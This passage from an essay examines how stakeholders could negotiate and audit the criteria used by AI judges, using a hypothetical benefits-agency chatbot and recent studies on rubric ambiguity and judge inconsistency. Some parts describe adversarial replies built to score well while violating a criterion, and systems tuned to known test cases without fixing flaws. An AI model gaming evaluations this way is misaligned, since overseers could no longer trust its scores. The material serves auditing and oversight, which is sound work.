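If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with a statement, it would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers chose that cut-off to keep 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They acknowledge that there was no "true" number to aim for.

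Multiplying stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but only if the software identifies the small one as a group. Suppose everyone in the benefits agency's group of twenty except the two claimants' representatives supports a criterion. If the software puts the representatives in their own group, the score is 1 × 0 = 0 and the criterion fails. If it puts them in a group of ten with eight supporters, based on their votes on other matters, the score is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 and the criterion passes. Innes's rule about major interests would block the criterion however the representatives voted on other matters.

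The project also screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because early trials had produced poor data even though the researchers tried to explain the subject. They assumed this wouldn't distort the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But people who have never heard of a language model may be among those who most need a benefits chatbot's replies to be clear.

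In the researchers' tests, the resulting chatbot showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution and did equally well on language and mathematics. These results are evidence about the chatbot's quality, but they don't show whether the participants would have recognised their wishes in it.

OpenAI has also asked the public for input, but on chatbot replies instead of rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the roughly 1,000 people behind the CoVal dataset each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible replies to each and explained their choices. OpenAI also had a model rank the same replies according to its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. This in effect made the model an AI judge with the Spec as its criteria. People agreed with that judge about 80% of the time.

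Where they disagreed, a researcher or another model drafted changes to the Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, partly because of risks that participants hadn't been asked to consider, such as large-scale political manipulation. The company didn't check the final proposals with the participants. It acknowledges that it may have misinterpreted them, and that a process with so many automated parts may not be legitimate enough.

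To test the CoVal criteria, Hitzig and colleagues asked 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones to rank new replies. People preferred the reply that scored higher on the crowd's criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This was a useful check on the scores, but it didn't let participants approve or amend the shortened rubric.

OpenAI's staff have much more influence over the final text than the public. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose a change and that "cross-functional stakeholders" approve the final version, with public feedback as one source of ideas. It also says that real consensus is often possible once people write down the trade-offs precisely. Mediators would recognise that experience, but it comes from colleagues who could argue with one another over a shared draft, while the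 public took part through surveys and feedback.

| Process | Who contributed | Who wrote the final text | Who had the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultEval session | Four teaching specialists | The same four | The administrator, according to the software |
| HealthBench | 262 physicians | Physicians | OpenAI, which built the test and chose the judge |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults with some familiarity with AI | Researchers | Researchers, who set the cut-off |
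| Public input on the Model Spec | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Researchers, with a model's help | OpenAI's internal reviewers |

The two projects that consulted the public gave it no control over the final wording, partly because a thousand people can't revise a draft together. It would be unfair to criticise a survey for not being a negotiation, but if a company presents survey-based criteria as something the public agreed to, it is claiming more than the survey can support.

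### What experts and lay people ask for

Lay people might still lose little from being left out if experts would write the same criteria. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compares criteria collected from both groups in 2024. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten lay people who had received advice from a dietitian or help with mathematics. Each person read a request to a chatbot, wrote criteria for a good reply, then looked at three actual replies and revised the criteria.

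The experts' criteria were more exact. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted the chatbot to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily amount of added sugar and at least 10% of the fibre and protein. A lay participant wanted the reply to list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. Lay people also asked for plain language, clear headings and food they could afford. Dietitians often wanted the chatbot to ask about the person before advising them. Before seeing any replies, they wrote an average of 2.6 criteria on follow-up questions, while the lay participants wrote none.

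Szymanski and colleagues conclude that experts care more about what a reply contains and lay people about how it presents the information. Their figures show a less clear division. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether a reply was understandable before they saw any replies, but afterwards they wrote 4.2 on average, compared with 1.8 for the lay people in the nutrition group. In mathematics, lay people wrote more of these criteria than experts, 1.2 against 0.2. So experts may care a lot about clarity once they have seen a confusing reply. A request for affordable food also concerns the content of the advice, not its presentation.

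The researchers use this distinction to decide when to involve each group. They recommend that experts set criteria at the start and that lay people comment later, during usability tests. This saves money, since developers run such tests anyway. But commenting later would put lay people at a disadvantage in a negotiation over criteria. A claimant who wanted replies to explain appeals, for example, would have to argue for changing a rubric the experts had already settled.

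The study can't show how lay people would fare in such an argument, because everyone worked alone. The lay participants were also an unusual group, as nine of the ten had a university degree. The researchers didn't test whether either set of criteria made a judge more reliable. They do show that experts and lay people start with different concerns, which is a reason to involve both while the rubric can still change.

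### Being present and being able to take part

Innes treats being present and being equally able to take part as separate conditions, though people often confuse them. HealthBench fails on presence, because patients had no part in writing its criteria. Collective Constitutional AI does better on presence, and Huang and colleagues argue that it was fair because every participant had an equal ability to express views and vote. But an equal vote is a modest kind of equality, because it gives people who don't understand how a statement would affect the chatbot the same weight as those who do, without helping them understand it.

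The *Short Guide* complains that Robert's Rules of Order, the traditional American manual for running meetings, intimidates people who don't know how to "table" or "second" a motion. They stop speaking, and those who know the procedure end up controlling the meeting. Writing criteria for a judge can have the same effect. One of the four specialists in the MultEval session asked whether there was a particular way to phrase them, and another couldn't tell whether comments on a proposal went to the judge or only to colleagues. Both had doctorates and had done similar work before. A claimant with the same questions might well not ask them.

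Some of this is easy to fix. Two of the experts whom Chiang and colleagues interviewed wanted time to think before talking to a group, and an agency can give people that time by sending sample replies a week early. The *Short Guide* tells organisers to find out who lacks a computer or an internet connection and help them. Claimants also shouldn't have to write in the style of a rubric. They could mark the sentence in a reply that would have made them give up, then explain why, and a drafter could turn that into a criterion and read it back to them. Reading it back would avoid the problem with show-and-tell, where the developer had to guess the expert's reasons.

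These measures would not show claimants how the judge will apply the criterion. A facilitator could find out how much this matters by showing everyone ten new replies and asking them to predict which would pass. If the vendor's engineer got nine right and the claimants' representatives got five, no better than chance, then the two sides would differ greatly in what they knew despite having equal speaking time. Closing that gap takes technical help, which joint fact-finding is meant to provide.

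People can be happy with a process without having this kind of knowledge. *What are human values* (2024) reports a trial in which 500 Americans described the values they would want a chatbot to follow on divisive subjects, such as abortion, and voted on which were wisest. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the result fair even if their own value hadn't come out on top. The values of people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top, although nobody had labelled them experts. That is encouraging for claimants, whose expertise comes mainly from experience. But the participants were assessing values, which anyone can read and consider. Representatives who approve criteria for a judge also rely on how a model will interpret them, and feeling well represented is no evidence of how it will do so.

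### Who can speak for claimants?

Nobody in the table of four processes was a representative in Susskind's sense, chosen by a group and accountable to it. The physicians relied on their professional judgement, and the survey participants spoke for themselves. Surveys have an advantage over representatives because they can reach people who belong to no organisation. But a sample of the whole population would mix claimants' answers with those of people who have never needed benefits, and survey respondents can't make a counter-offer. The benefits agency could survey only claimants and give the results to their two representatives, who would then know whether the people they spoke for shared their priorities.

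The *Short Guide* has a neutral assessor look for representatives by first interviewing the obvious parties and asking each of them who else could contribute to the process or block it. Those who come to the first meeting then look for groups whose absence would damage the process's credibility. For the benefits agency, the obvious parties might include a claimants' union and a legal aid office. Later steps might add a charity that works with people who have limited English, who could have their own reasons to worry about how a chatbot phrases things.

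Claimants would still be heavily outnumbered with two seats out of twenty. The Guide suggests that an executive committee, with one member from each major category of stakeholder, make decisions between meetings. If the agency's group had five such categories, claimants would hold one of the five committee seats. That could matter a good deal for an AI judge, because a vendor may want to change the model or its instructions between full meetings.

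Some claimants are very hard to represent. A person who reads a discouraging reply and never applies doesn't join a claimants' union, and may never learn that they were eligible. A helpline worker who hears from people after they have given up might be a good proxy for them. The Guide requires all the other participants to agree both to having a proxy and to the particular person. This helps keep out impostors, but it also lets the agency or the vendor veto a proxy who is likely to give them trouble. It would be safer to let the claimants' representatives nominate someone and allow the others to object only on stated grounds, such as a conflict of interest.

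Choosing a proxy also involves a trade-off between skill and experience. A legal aid lawyer who has challenged automated decisions in court may be able to question the vendor's engineer closely, but may never have had to choose between a bus fare and a phone bill. With two seats, claimants could choose one person for each kind of knowledge. This would work only if the two had time to talk between meetings, since neither could do the other's job.

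A developer can use an AI persona as a cheaper stand-in for real people by instructing a language model to respond as a particular kind of person, such as a student applying for food assistance. In MultEval, the judge can similarly evaluate outputs from the point of view of another role in the project. Chiang and colleagues intended this as a reminder to consult the real people, not a replacement for them. One of their specialists liked the idea of personas for different academic subjects, which suggests that even a careful group might readily come to rely on them.

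A persona may well raise objections that nobody in the room has thought of. Today's models are much better at this than the ones Szymanski and colleagues tested in 2024, whose criteria mostly repeated the request in general terms. The persona's main weakness as a representative is that no claimants chose it, it has no benefits to lose, and its agreement commits nobody. Whoever writes its instructions also decides what sort of claimant it portrays, and in the benefits agency's case that would probably be the vendor.

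If the persona and the judge run on the same model, they may also share blind spots, so the persona could approve of a reply for the same mistaken reason that the judge passes it. Chen and colleagues describe a related bias, in which a model gives inflated marks when it scores with a rubric it wrote. A persona is more useful before a meeting than in one. The claimants' representatives could ask it for twenty replies that might put a student off applying, then show those replies to some students.

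## Does agreeing on the criteria mean agreeing on the judge?

Suppose all twenty members of the benefits agency's group sign the criterion "must not discourage an eligible person from applying". The agency's representatives take this to rule out replies that tell people not to bother. The two claimants' representatives think it also rules out replies that explain the rules correctly but never say how to apply, because people who get those may give up too. Everyone is happy with the wording, so nobody mentions the difference.

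The vendor then runs the judge on 1,000 past replies. Forty of them explicitly discourage people, with lines such as "students rarely qualify, so it isn't worth applying". Another 80 don't say how to apply.

| Replies | Narrow reading: explicit discouragement only | Broad reading: leaving out a way to apply also counts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 that discourage explicitly | Fail | Fail |
| 80 that leave out a way to apply | Pass | Fail |
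| 880 others | Pass | Pass |
| Total that pass | 960 | 880 |

A judge that uses the narrow reading passes 80 replies that some signatories thought they had ruled out, which is two-thirds of the replies the broad reading would catch. But a narrow judge and a broad one would agree on the other 920 of the 1,000 replies, so a vendor could make the difference sound minor by reporting 92% agreement.

The broad reading has drawbacks too. Eighty more replies would have to wait for staff, and some of them may have gone to people who had already applied and only wanted to check a rule. If the criterion had stated the broad reading, the agency might not have signed it.

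### One reading for every case

Negotiators often leave wording open on purpose. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) point out in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that diplomats draft vague clauses so that states with different interests can all sign. The signatories put off part of their dispute until somebody has to apply the clause, when they can argue about a real case.

An AI judge has to give a verdict on every reply it receives, including the first. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "ambiguity collapse" when a language model settles on one of a word's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the arguments through which people would normally choose between them. If an agreement depended on the word staying open to different readings, fixing its meaning can break the agreement, which they call "coalition fracture". They support this with examples, such as machine-learning systems that make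 policymakers choose a single explicit objective where several had coexisted, but don't measure how often it happens. In the benefits case, the coalition might not fracture, because the claimants' representatives may never find out which reading the judge uses.

Defining "discourage" should leave less to dispute, but each new definition has borderline cases of its own. Gur-Arieh and colleagues explain this limit by separating ambiguity, where a word has several distinct meanings, from vagueness, where one meaning has unclear boundaries. "Discourage" is ambiguous because it could refer to what a reply says or to what it leaves out. The group could fix that by adding "a reply that gives no way to apply counts as discouraging", but the judge would still have to decide whether a phone number at the end of a long reply counts as a way to apply.

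Vague wording may also win less support than negotiators expect. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, predicted that vaguer statements would attract broader agreement in two large public discussions. They found no such relationship, and vagueness seemed to weaken strong support instead of winning over opponents. Those participants were reacting to statements rather than negotiating, so a vague word may still help an agency that has to give something up to get a signature. Even so, facilitators have reason to try clearer wording before assuming that it will drive people away.

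### How closely do verdicts follow the text?

Some judges don't apply one reading of the criteria consistently, so the group can't rely on finding out which reading a judge uses. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained classifiers to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of the criteria, without the replies. The classifiers did better than chance on HealthBench criteria and on a separate set of criteria for research questions, in some cases scoring above 0.8 on standard measures where 1 is perfect.

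That result is weaker than it sounds, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Most medical chatbots are polite and few name an exact dose, so the text of a criterion would help predict even a perfect judge's verdict. To account for this, Bagaria and colleagues ran two further tests. In one, they had the judge assess two replies on the same criterion, one written to meet it and one to violate it. The verdict changed as it should have in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the other, they kept the reply fixed and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for replies from one chatbot and 32.2% for those from another.

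Some reversals shouldn't change the verdict. A reply that never mentions a blood test, for example, fails both "recommends a blood test" and "advises against a blood test". The larger problem is that the study's only judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Bagaria and colleagues say the model's capacity doesn't explain their results, but they can't know that from testing one judge. The study doesn't show how current judges behave, but it suggests a good way to test them. The vendor's engineer could replace "must not discourage" with "must discourage" and count how many of the 40 explicit cases change from fail to pass.

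Newer judges have a subtler problem. They can apply a rule differently when other rules are present. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six judges, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's Model Spec and 500 conversations. Each judge applied every rule both on its own and as part of the full set. Depending on the judge, 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules got significantly different verdicts in the two settings, and nearly all the changes were towards leniency in the full set. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent to try melatonin for a few weeks, saying it was generally safe for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violation when given all 57.

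The study can't show which verdict was right, since a judge given one rule at a time may report violations too readily. But the difference matters to anyone who tests a criterion before agreeing to it. An engineer might test "must not discourage" by itself, then put the whole rubric into one call to save money, and end up with a more lenient judge than the one the group approved. Telling the judge to go through the rules one by one doesn't reliably fix this. Liao and colleagues found that it reduced inconsistency for three of the six judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and increased it for two, including Claude Haiku 5.5.

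Changes that seem clerical can also affect verdicts. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed scoring scales, so that 1 rather than 5 meant excellent, without changing the descriptions of each level. In 30 of 35 combinations of judge and test, reversing the scale caused more disagreement than having the judge score the same material twice, by more than a small margin for noise. When scoring news summaries, GPT-4o mini gave the same score 90.1% of the time on a repeat run but only 65.2% after a reversal. The newer GPT-5.4 dropped much less, from 86.2% to 81.9%, but on a ten-point scale it fell from 74.4% to 58.9%.

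Rewording an AI judge's instructions seems to affect its judgments more when the criteria are loose than when they are concrete. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) measured how well each of five judges agreed with itself when its instructions were rephrased, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The judges scored 0.89 with identical instructions. With rephrased ones, they averaged 0.69 on whether an answer was grounded in its evidence, but between 0.26 and 0.39 on qualities such as whether a reply was interesting. People given the same rephrasings scored 0.80.

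The five models included older ones such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so current models may be more consistent. Some of the rephrasings also changed the meaning slightly. One version asked whether a reply was understandable, and another asked whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend", which is a higher standard. The judges may have been responding to a real difference in meaning that the researchers and their annotators overlooked. Negotiators could easily overlook it too, and let someone tidy the agreed wording. The four specialists who tried MultEval had trouble predicting the effects of much more deliberate edits.

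### When the text does settle the matter

There is good evidence that concrete criteria can hold different judges to the same standard. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) built imaginary cloud computing systems with known security flaws and had Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 grade reports about them. The researchers knew which reports were correct, and a report had to meet every criterion to pass.

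| Rubric | Correct reports that passed |
|---|---|
| Six yes-or-no checks, written by hand for each system | 95.8–100%, depending on the judge |
| Twelve yes-or-no checks, written by a model for each system | 0–4.2%, depending on the judge |
| General qualities scored from 1 to 5, with 5 needed to pass | 12.5% (Haiku), 56.2% (Sonnet), 79.2% (Opus) |

The three judges nearly agreed when they used yes-or-no checks. Almost everything failed the model-written checks because they required things the task did not, such as advice on how to fix a flaw. With the general scale, the result depended heavily on the judge because the judges applied different thresholds for a 5. Asgari and colleagues conclude that the standard comes mainly from the rubric and that the judge largely applies it.

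That conclusion probably holds for questions like theirs, such as whether a report names an exposed storage account. It is less secure for "discourage", which requires judging how a reader will react. Their three judges also came from one company. *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of how well models follow complicated instructions, used judges from two companies to score the same saved responses. The average pass rate was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6, 64.3% with GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. These gaps are modest, but the largest, about 7 points, would amount to about 70 of the agency's 1,000 replies.

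As the table suggests, the group could replace "must not discourage" with "gives at least one working way to apply" and "does not advise an eligible person against applying". Different judges would probably agree much more about these criteria. But to write them, the agency and the claimants' representatives would need to have the argument that the vaguer wording let them avoid.

Stakeholders would also have to agree on how to combine the verdicts on individual criteria, which can matter more than how the criteria are worded. When Asgari and colleagues allowed a report to pass despite failing one of the model-written checks, the share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to 69.4%. Three rounds of rewording by a model had not raised it above 5.6%. A group that negotiates only the wording and leaves the scoring rule to the vendor may be giving up the more important decision.

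### Auditing the judge instead of the rubric

Since a sensible rubric can produce a poor judge, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, argue that the thing to audit is the judge and rubric in combination. They write it like this:

$$M_{J,r}(p,x)=J(p,x;r)$$

Here *J* is the judging model, *r* is the rubric, *p* is the user's request and *x* is the reply. *M* is the resulting evaluator, which changes whenever *J* or *r* does.

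Roy and colleagues check whether each criterion is well formed, whether the verdicts are stable, whether the rubric helps the judge predict which replies people prefer, and whether a bad reply can get a high score. For the last check, one model writes replies meant to score well while violating the point of a criterion, the judge scores them, and another model checks whether the high-scoring ones really do violate it. In the benefits example, such a reply might say "We warmly encourage you to apply!" but give no address, link or phone number.

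Roy and colleagues applied the audit to rubrics from six methods, and none came out best on everything. Agreement between judges was a poor predictor of how easy a rubric was to cheat. Three judges agreed fairly well on rubrics from one method (0.558, where 1 is perfect agreement), but 51.7% of the attacks succeeded. Only 29.7% succeeded against rubrics from another method, even though agreement was lower, at 0.319. Roy and colleagues reduced successful attacks on their own rubrics from 46.4% to 36.0% by editing them, with almost no loss of agreement. The exact rates are uncertain because people confirmed only 72.7% of the cheats that the checking model identified.

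PReMISE would only partly help the benefits group. It measures success by what people prefer overall, and Roy and colleagues say it isn't meant for rules that should override preferences. "Must not discourage an eligible person" may well be such a rule. If most readers like short replies, a rubric fitted to their preferences could reward leaving out the instructions on how to apply.

An easier check is to ask a second judge and treat agreement as a sign that the criterion is clear, but this can mislead. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave language models from three companies, and a simpler kind of model called Jev, identical criteria to apply to essays, chatbot replies and other texts. On rating-scale criteria, the judges agreed with one another more than with the people who had labelled the texts. Where Jev was most confident and wrong, 96.0%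 of the language models' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors too. Two judges could therefore agree that the 80 replies pass, and the group still wouldn't know whether they had applied the criterion as its members meant it.

Clarifying a rubric's wording until judges agree has the same weakness. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, identified the parts of a rubric on which five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5, disagreed most, and had a model rewrite them. On one of three sets of texts, the judges' agreement with each other rose by 0.069, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their agreement with human experts did not detectably change on any of the three. The model rewrote the rubric without access to the experts' ratings, so it had no information about which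 reading they favoured.

The best recent AI judges can match human experts about as well as the experts match each other. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas, and their scores correlated at 0.57 on average. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. But a judge can only match people to the extent that they agree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined 400 short descriptions of software changes that six people had rated. All six gave the same score for how well a description said what had changed in only 8.5% of cases. Researchers usually reduce such ratings to their median and count a judge as correct if its score comes close to the median.

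In the benefits group, taking the median would settle the dispute without anyone noticing there was one. If eighteen members passed a reply that left out how to apply, but the two members representing claimants failed it, the median verdict would be a pass. A judge could then match the group's verdicts perfectly and still be wrong by the claimants' standard on every reply with that omission.

### People find out what they meant by looking at cases

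The claimants' representatives might not know they hold the broad reading until they see one of the 80 replies. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes this problem in a study of EvalGen, an early tool for building AI judges. Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but could only work out what their criteria were by grading. As they graded, they refined or changed the criteria, which the researchers called criteria drift. One participant noticed only while grading that some outputs kept the hashtags from the original posts, while others mentioned the same brands without hashtags.

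Szymanski and colleagues saw people add and refine criteria in the same way, but they ask how much of this is a real change in standards and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs. Someone who sees three curt replies may add a criterion about warmth that they would have forgotten after three friendly ones. Either way, members who sign the criteria before grading anything may not have finished working them out. It would be better to have them grade a varied set of replies separately and compare their verdicts before anyone settles the wording.

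Dong and colleagues offer a way to measure the disagreement that this would reveal. They ask people whether a text permits each of a set of cases. In a simplified version, if $\bar{x}$ is the share who say that it does, the disagreement about that case is

$$d = 4\,\bar{x}\,(1-\bar{x})$$

This value is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. The ambiguity of the text is the average over all cases. The method doesn't require access to the judge, so any facilitator could use it with printed replies.

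It could still miss the claimants' objection. For a reply that only the two claimants would fail, $\bar{x}$ is 0.9 and *d* is 0.36. If 8% of replies are like this and nobody disagrees about the rest, the average *d* is only about 0.03, and the criterion looks almost perfectly clear. Dong and colleagues recommend choosing difficult cases, which would raise the average. A facilitator should also look separately at every reply on which one major interest disagrees with the rest.

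Verdicts on cases can also improve the written criteria. Asgari and colleagues showed a model 36 reports already marked pass or fail, and the model added a check for whether a report had left out any real weakness. The new rubric caught every such omission in their tests, including kinds the rubric's author had not anticipated. Then they had models review the rubric for ambiguity and gaps, as a vendor might do before launch. The models deleted the check as too vague, and the share of omissions caught fell from 100% to between 8% and 25%. The claimants' objection in the benefits example is also about an omission, so it could be lost in the same kind of review. To prevent this, the group could sign its verdicts on a set of replies along with the criteria, and require any revised judge to reproduce those verdicts.

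### Officials interpret texts too

A defender of AI judges can fairly reply that signing a text has never settled how it will be applied. Officials interpret the rules they apply, and two caseworkers may read "discourage" differently. The agency's staff already decide which replies go out, so the judge would replace many readings with one, and claimants would at least no longer depend on who was on duty.

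Gur-Arieh and colleagues answer that institutions usually interpret texts through recognisable procedures, with reasons that people can trace and decisions that they can appeal. Liao and colleagues add that lawyers have explicit principles for reading one rule in the light of others, while a judge model does this without showing how. These points apply better to courts than to a busy benefits office, where a caseworker may approve a reply in ten seconds and record no reason. The stronger objection is scale, because a caseworker with a narrow reading affects only the replies they handle, whereas a judge model with a narrow reading passes all 80, with no colleague who might read the criteria differently and catch some of them.

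But people can run a judge on thousands of cases before anyone signs, which is a great advantage over an official. Han and Kim collected 129,770 verdicts in about a day for $236.69. At that average price, the agency could test one criterion on all 1,000 replies for less than $2. The engineer could then change a word and run the test again. Nobody can ask a future caseworker to make 1,000 decisions in advance, let alone repeat them with new wording.

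Such tests can also reveal doubtful cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content moderation method in which a model judges each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts conflict, people review the case and consider whether the policy needs rewriting. In the benefits example, this could flag some of the 80 replies for the group, but not if the judge used the narrow reading under every paraphrase.

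How useful these tests are to the fifteen members who can't run the judge depends on who chooses the cases and decides the right answers. Suppose the vendor's engineer labels the 40 explicit replies as failures and the other 960 as passes. The judge agrees every time, so the engineer truthfully reports 100% accuracy. The claimants' representatives are now more confident in a judge that uses the reading they would have rejected.

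Testing can even leave them worse off in the negotiation than they would be with a human official. Neither side can be sure how caseworkers will interpret a sentence the group has agreed on, so both have a reason to make it clearer. With an AI judge, the agency and the vendor can test how it applies the sentence before they sign. If the vague wording already produces the verdicts they want, they have little reason to improve it, and only the other side is taking a risk.

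The claimants' representatives could recover some of the advantage by reading replies that the judge has passed, which takes no skill in testing software. If the judge uses the narrow reading, a random sample of 20 of its 960 passes has about an 83% chance of including at least one reply that leaves out a way to apply. The representatives would still have to trust the vendor's claims that the sample was random and that the agency will use the same judge.

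## What must be open to view, and to whom?

*A Short Guide to Consensus Building* says outsiders should be able to see how a group worked, from its mandate and members to its finances and final report. The benefits agency could publish all of this, and a claimant who read it all would still not know which model uses the criteria, what else its instructions contain, or whether it passes a reply that never explains how to apply for a benefit. The Guide's list works well when the final report contains the decision, such as a plan for sharing water. With an AI judge, the report contains only the criteria, and the judge decides later whether each reply meets them.

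Innes wants everyone in the process to have "access to and understanding of the same information". Whether they do depends on their skill and on how much of the judge they can see, though more access isn't always more useful. They might see only the criteria, or also the full instructions and settings, the judge's verdicts on published cases or on cases they choose themselves, or the model itself.

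### Reading about the judge

Someone who knows how to test software can read the criteria alone and point out words with two meanings, criteria that overlap, and criteria that a model will probably apply inconsistently. They can't tell from the criteria which meaning the judge uses. A claimant with no technical training can't either, but may be quicker to notice what the criteria leave out, such as appeals.

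Outside experts and lay readers can both learn more from the judge's full instructions and settings. If the judge runs on a model that anyone can rent, an outside expert who has the exact instructions can build a copy and test it without asking the vendor for a login. The copy may stop matching the original, because companies can update or withdraw their models without notice, as Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLJ Cards*. A lay reader can't build a copy but can read the instructions, which are in ordinary language, and see why a line such as "if in doubt, pass the reply" matters. It is much harder to tell which less obvious lines affect the verdicts.

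*LLJ Cards* is a guide to what developers should document about an AI judge. It has 45 questions on five cards, which cover the context, the criteria, the prototypes, the final set-up and the evaluation. A developer who answers them all discloses the model's version and the date they used it, the exact prompt, how the program computes the final score, and which other models and prompts they tried. The developer also states what the criteria miss, whose values they embed, and whether they changed after the judge was tuned. In the benefits example, an honest answer to the last question would reveal that a vendor had adjusted the agreed wording to get better test results.

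But the developer answers these questions about its own work, and the cards include no outside check on the answers. The questions under "Stakeholders" cover the setting, the audience for the evaluation and the developers' background. Another card has a question about how the developer selected the criteria, but no card has one about whether the people affected agreed to them. The benefits group could add that question and one about which objections remain.

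Even complete documentation could leave claimants little better off. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, list ten limits of transparency as a way to hold algorithms to account. For example, an organisation can hide important facts among many trivial ones, and disclosure leaves individuals to find and interpret the information themselves. Ananny and Crawford also argue that seeing inside a complex system isn't the same as understanding it, and that people learn how such systems behave by interacting with them. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, add that algorithms can't be held to account without a critical audience. In the benefits group, much of that audience would be two claimants' representatives with limited time, who would probably learn more from an afternoon studying the judge's verdicts than from its documentation.

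### Looking at verdicts

Once the vendor publishes verdicts on real replies, people can start to see how the judge applies the criteria. A claimant can point to a reply that the judge passed and say that it would have made them give up. Someone with technical skill can also recalculate the vendor's figures and look for patterns by topic, length or language. Neither can learn how the judge treats kinds of reply that the vendor left out. Good results on known cases also may not carry over to others. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that developers who know what a test contains can change a system's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

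A summary figure can hide a serious problem even when the vendor calculates the figure honestly. For example, a panel of people might mark 1,000 replies, 900 in English and 100 in Spanish, and the judge might mark the same ones.

| Language | Replies | Verdicts that match the panel's | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Spanish | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Both | 1,000 | 925 | 92.5% |

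The overall figure is only 2.5 points below the English one, so a reader could easily miss the problem in Spanish. Spanish replies make up a tenth of the total but account for 30 of the 75 disagreements, or 40%. The vendor could even report progress after making things worse for Spanish speakers. If agreement rose to 98% in English and fell to 50% in Spanish, the overall figure would rise to 93.2%.

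*LLJ Cards* asks developers whether they present results without averaging them together, which would expose this gap. A claimants' representative can ask for the Spanish figure without knowing statistics, but somebody has to think of asking, and the agency's records have to allow the comparison. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains, for example, that New York City's rules on hiring software require auditors to compare results by race and sex but forbid them to infer either, so people whose records lack this information are left out. The benefits agency can easily tell which replies are in Spanish, but it probably has no record of which claimants find official letters hard to read.

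### Submitting new cases

People who can submit their own cases can change one thing at a time. They could give the judge two replies that are identical except for a link to the application form, or the same reply in English and Spanish. This is black-box access, in which a tester sees a system's inputs and outputs but not its inner workings. Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least this much access, and compare it to being able to crash-test a car. Their main reason is that it produces evidence about the actual system. Knowing a model's training data, training method or architecture can't settle how it behaves, because models that share any one of these can behave very differently.

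Cen and Alur add that black-box testing doesn't necessarily take technical proficiency. This is truer of running a test than of interpreting the results. A claimant can paste in the reply that made them give up, and if the judge passes it, they have shown that the judge can make that mistake. That failure is harder to misread than a run of correct verdicts.

Say the group tests 50 replies picked at random and finds no errors. If the judge's true error rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result is $(1-p)^{50}$. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

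$$(1-p)^{50}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/50}\approx 0.058$$

So the group can rule out only error rates above about 6%, which means the judge could still make nearly 60 mistakes in 1,000 replies. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 cases without an error, because $0.99^{n}$ doesn't drop below 0.05 until *n* reaches 299. Dividing 3 by the number of cases without an error gives roughly the highest error rate the group can't rule out.

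Smaller groups of claimants need their own tests. If a tenth of the replies are in Spanish, a random sample of 300 will include only about 30 of them, enough to rule out error rates above roughly 10% for Spanish replies. Making the 1% claim for both languages would take about 300 replies in each. Running the judge on 600 replies costs very little, but people must first decide the right verdicts, which takes 20 hours at two minutes a reply.

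The number of tests needed also depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test and compare its starting assumption to a legal presumption. If the group presumes that the judge is sound until someone finds a fault, that presumption still holds after 50 clean cases. If it presumes an error rate above 1%, the vendor needs about 300 clean cases to rebut it. Putting the burden on the vendor seems fairer here, since the vendor can run the tests and most of the group can't.

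These calculations apply only to random cases. The group also needs replies that people choose because they look difficult, which are better for finding faults but can't show how common the faults are. Casper and colleagues warn that an AI system has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers rely on hunches about which ones matter. That is a good reason to let claimants choose some of the difficult cases. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that a developer's own staff have the deepest technical access, while users and outside researchers often see behaviour that doesn't come up in controlled tests.

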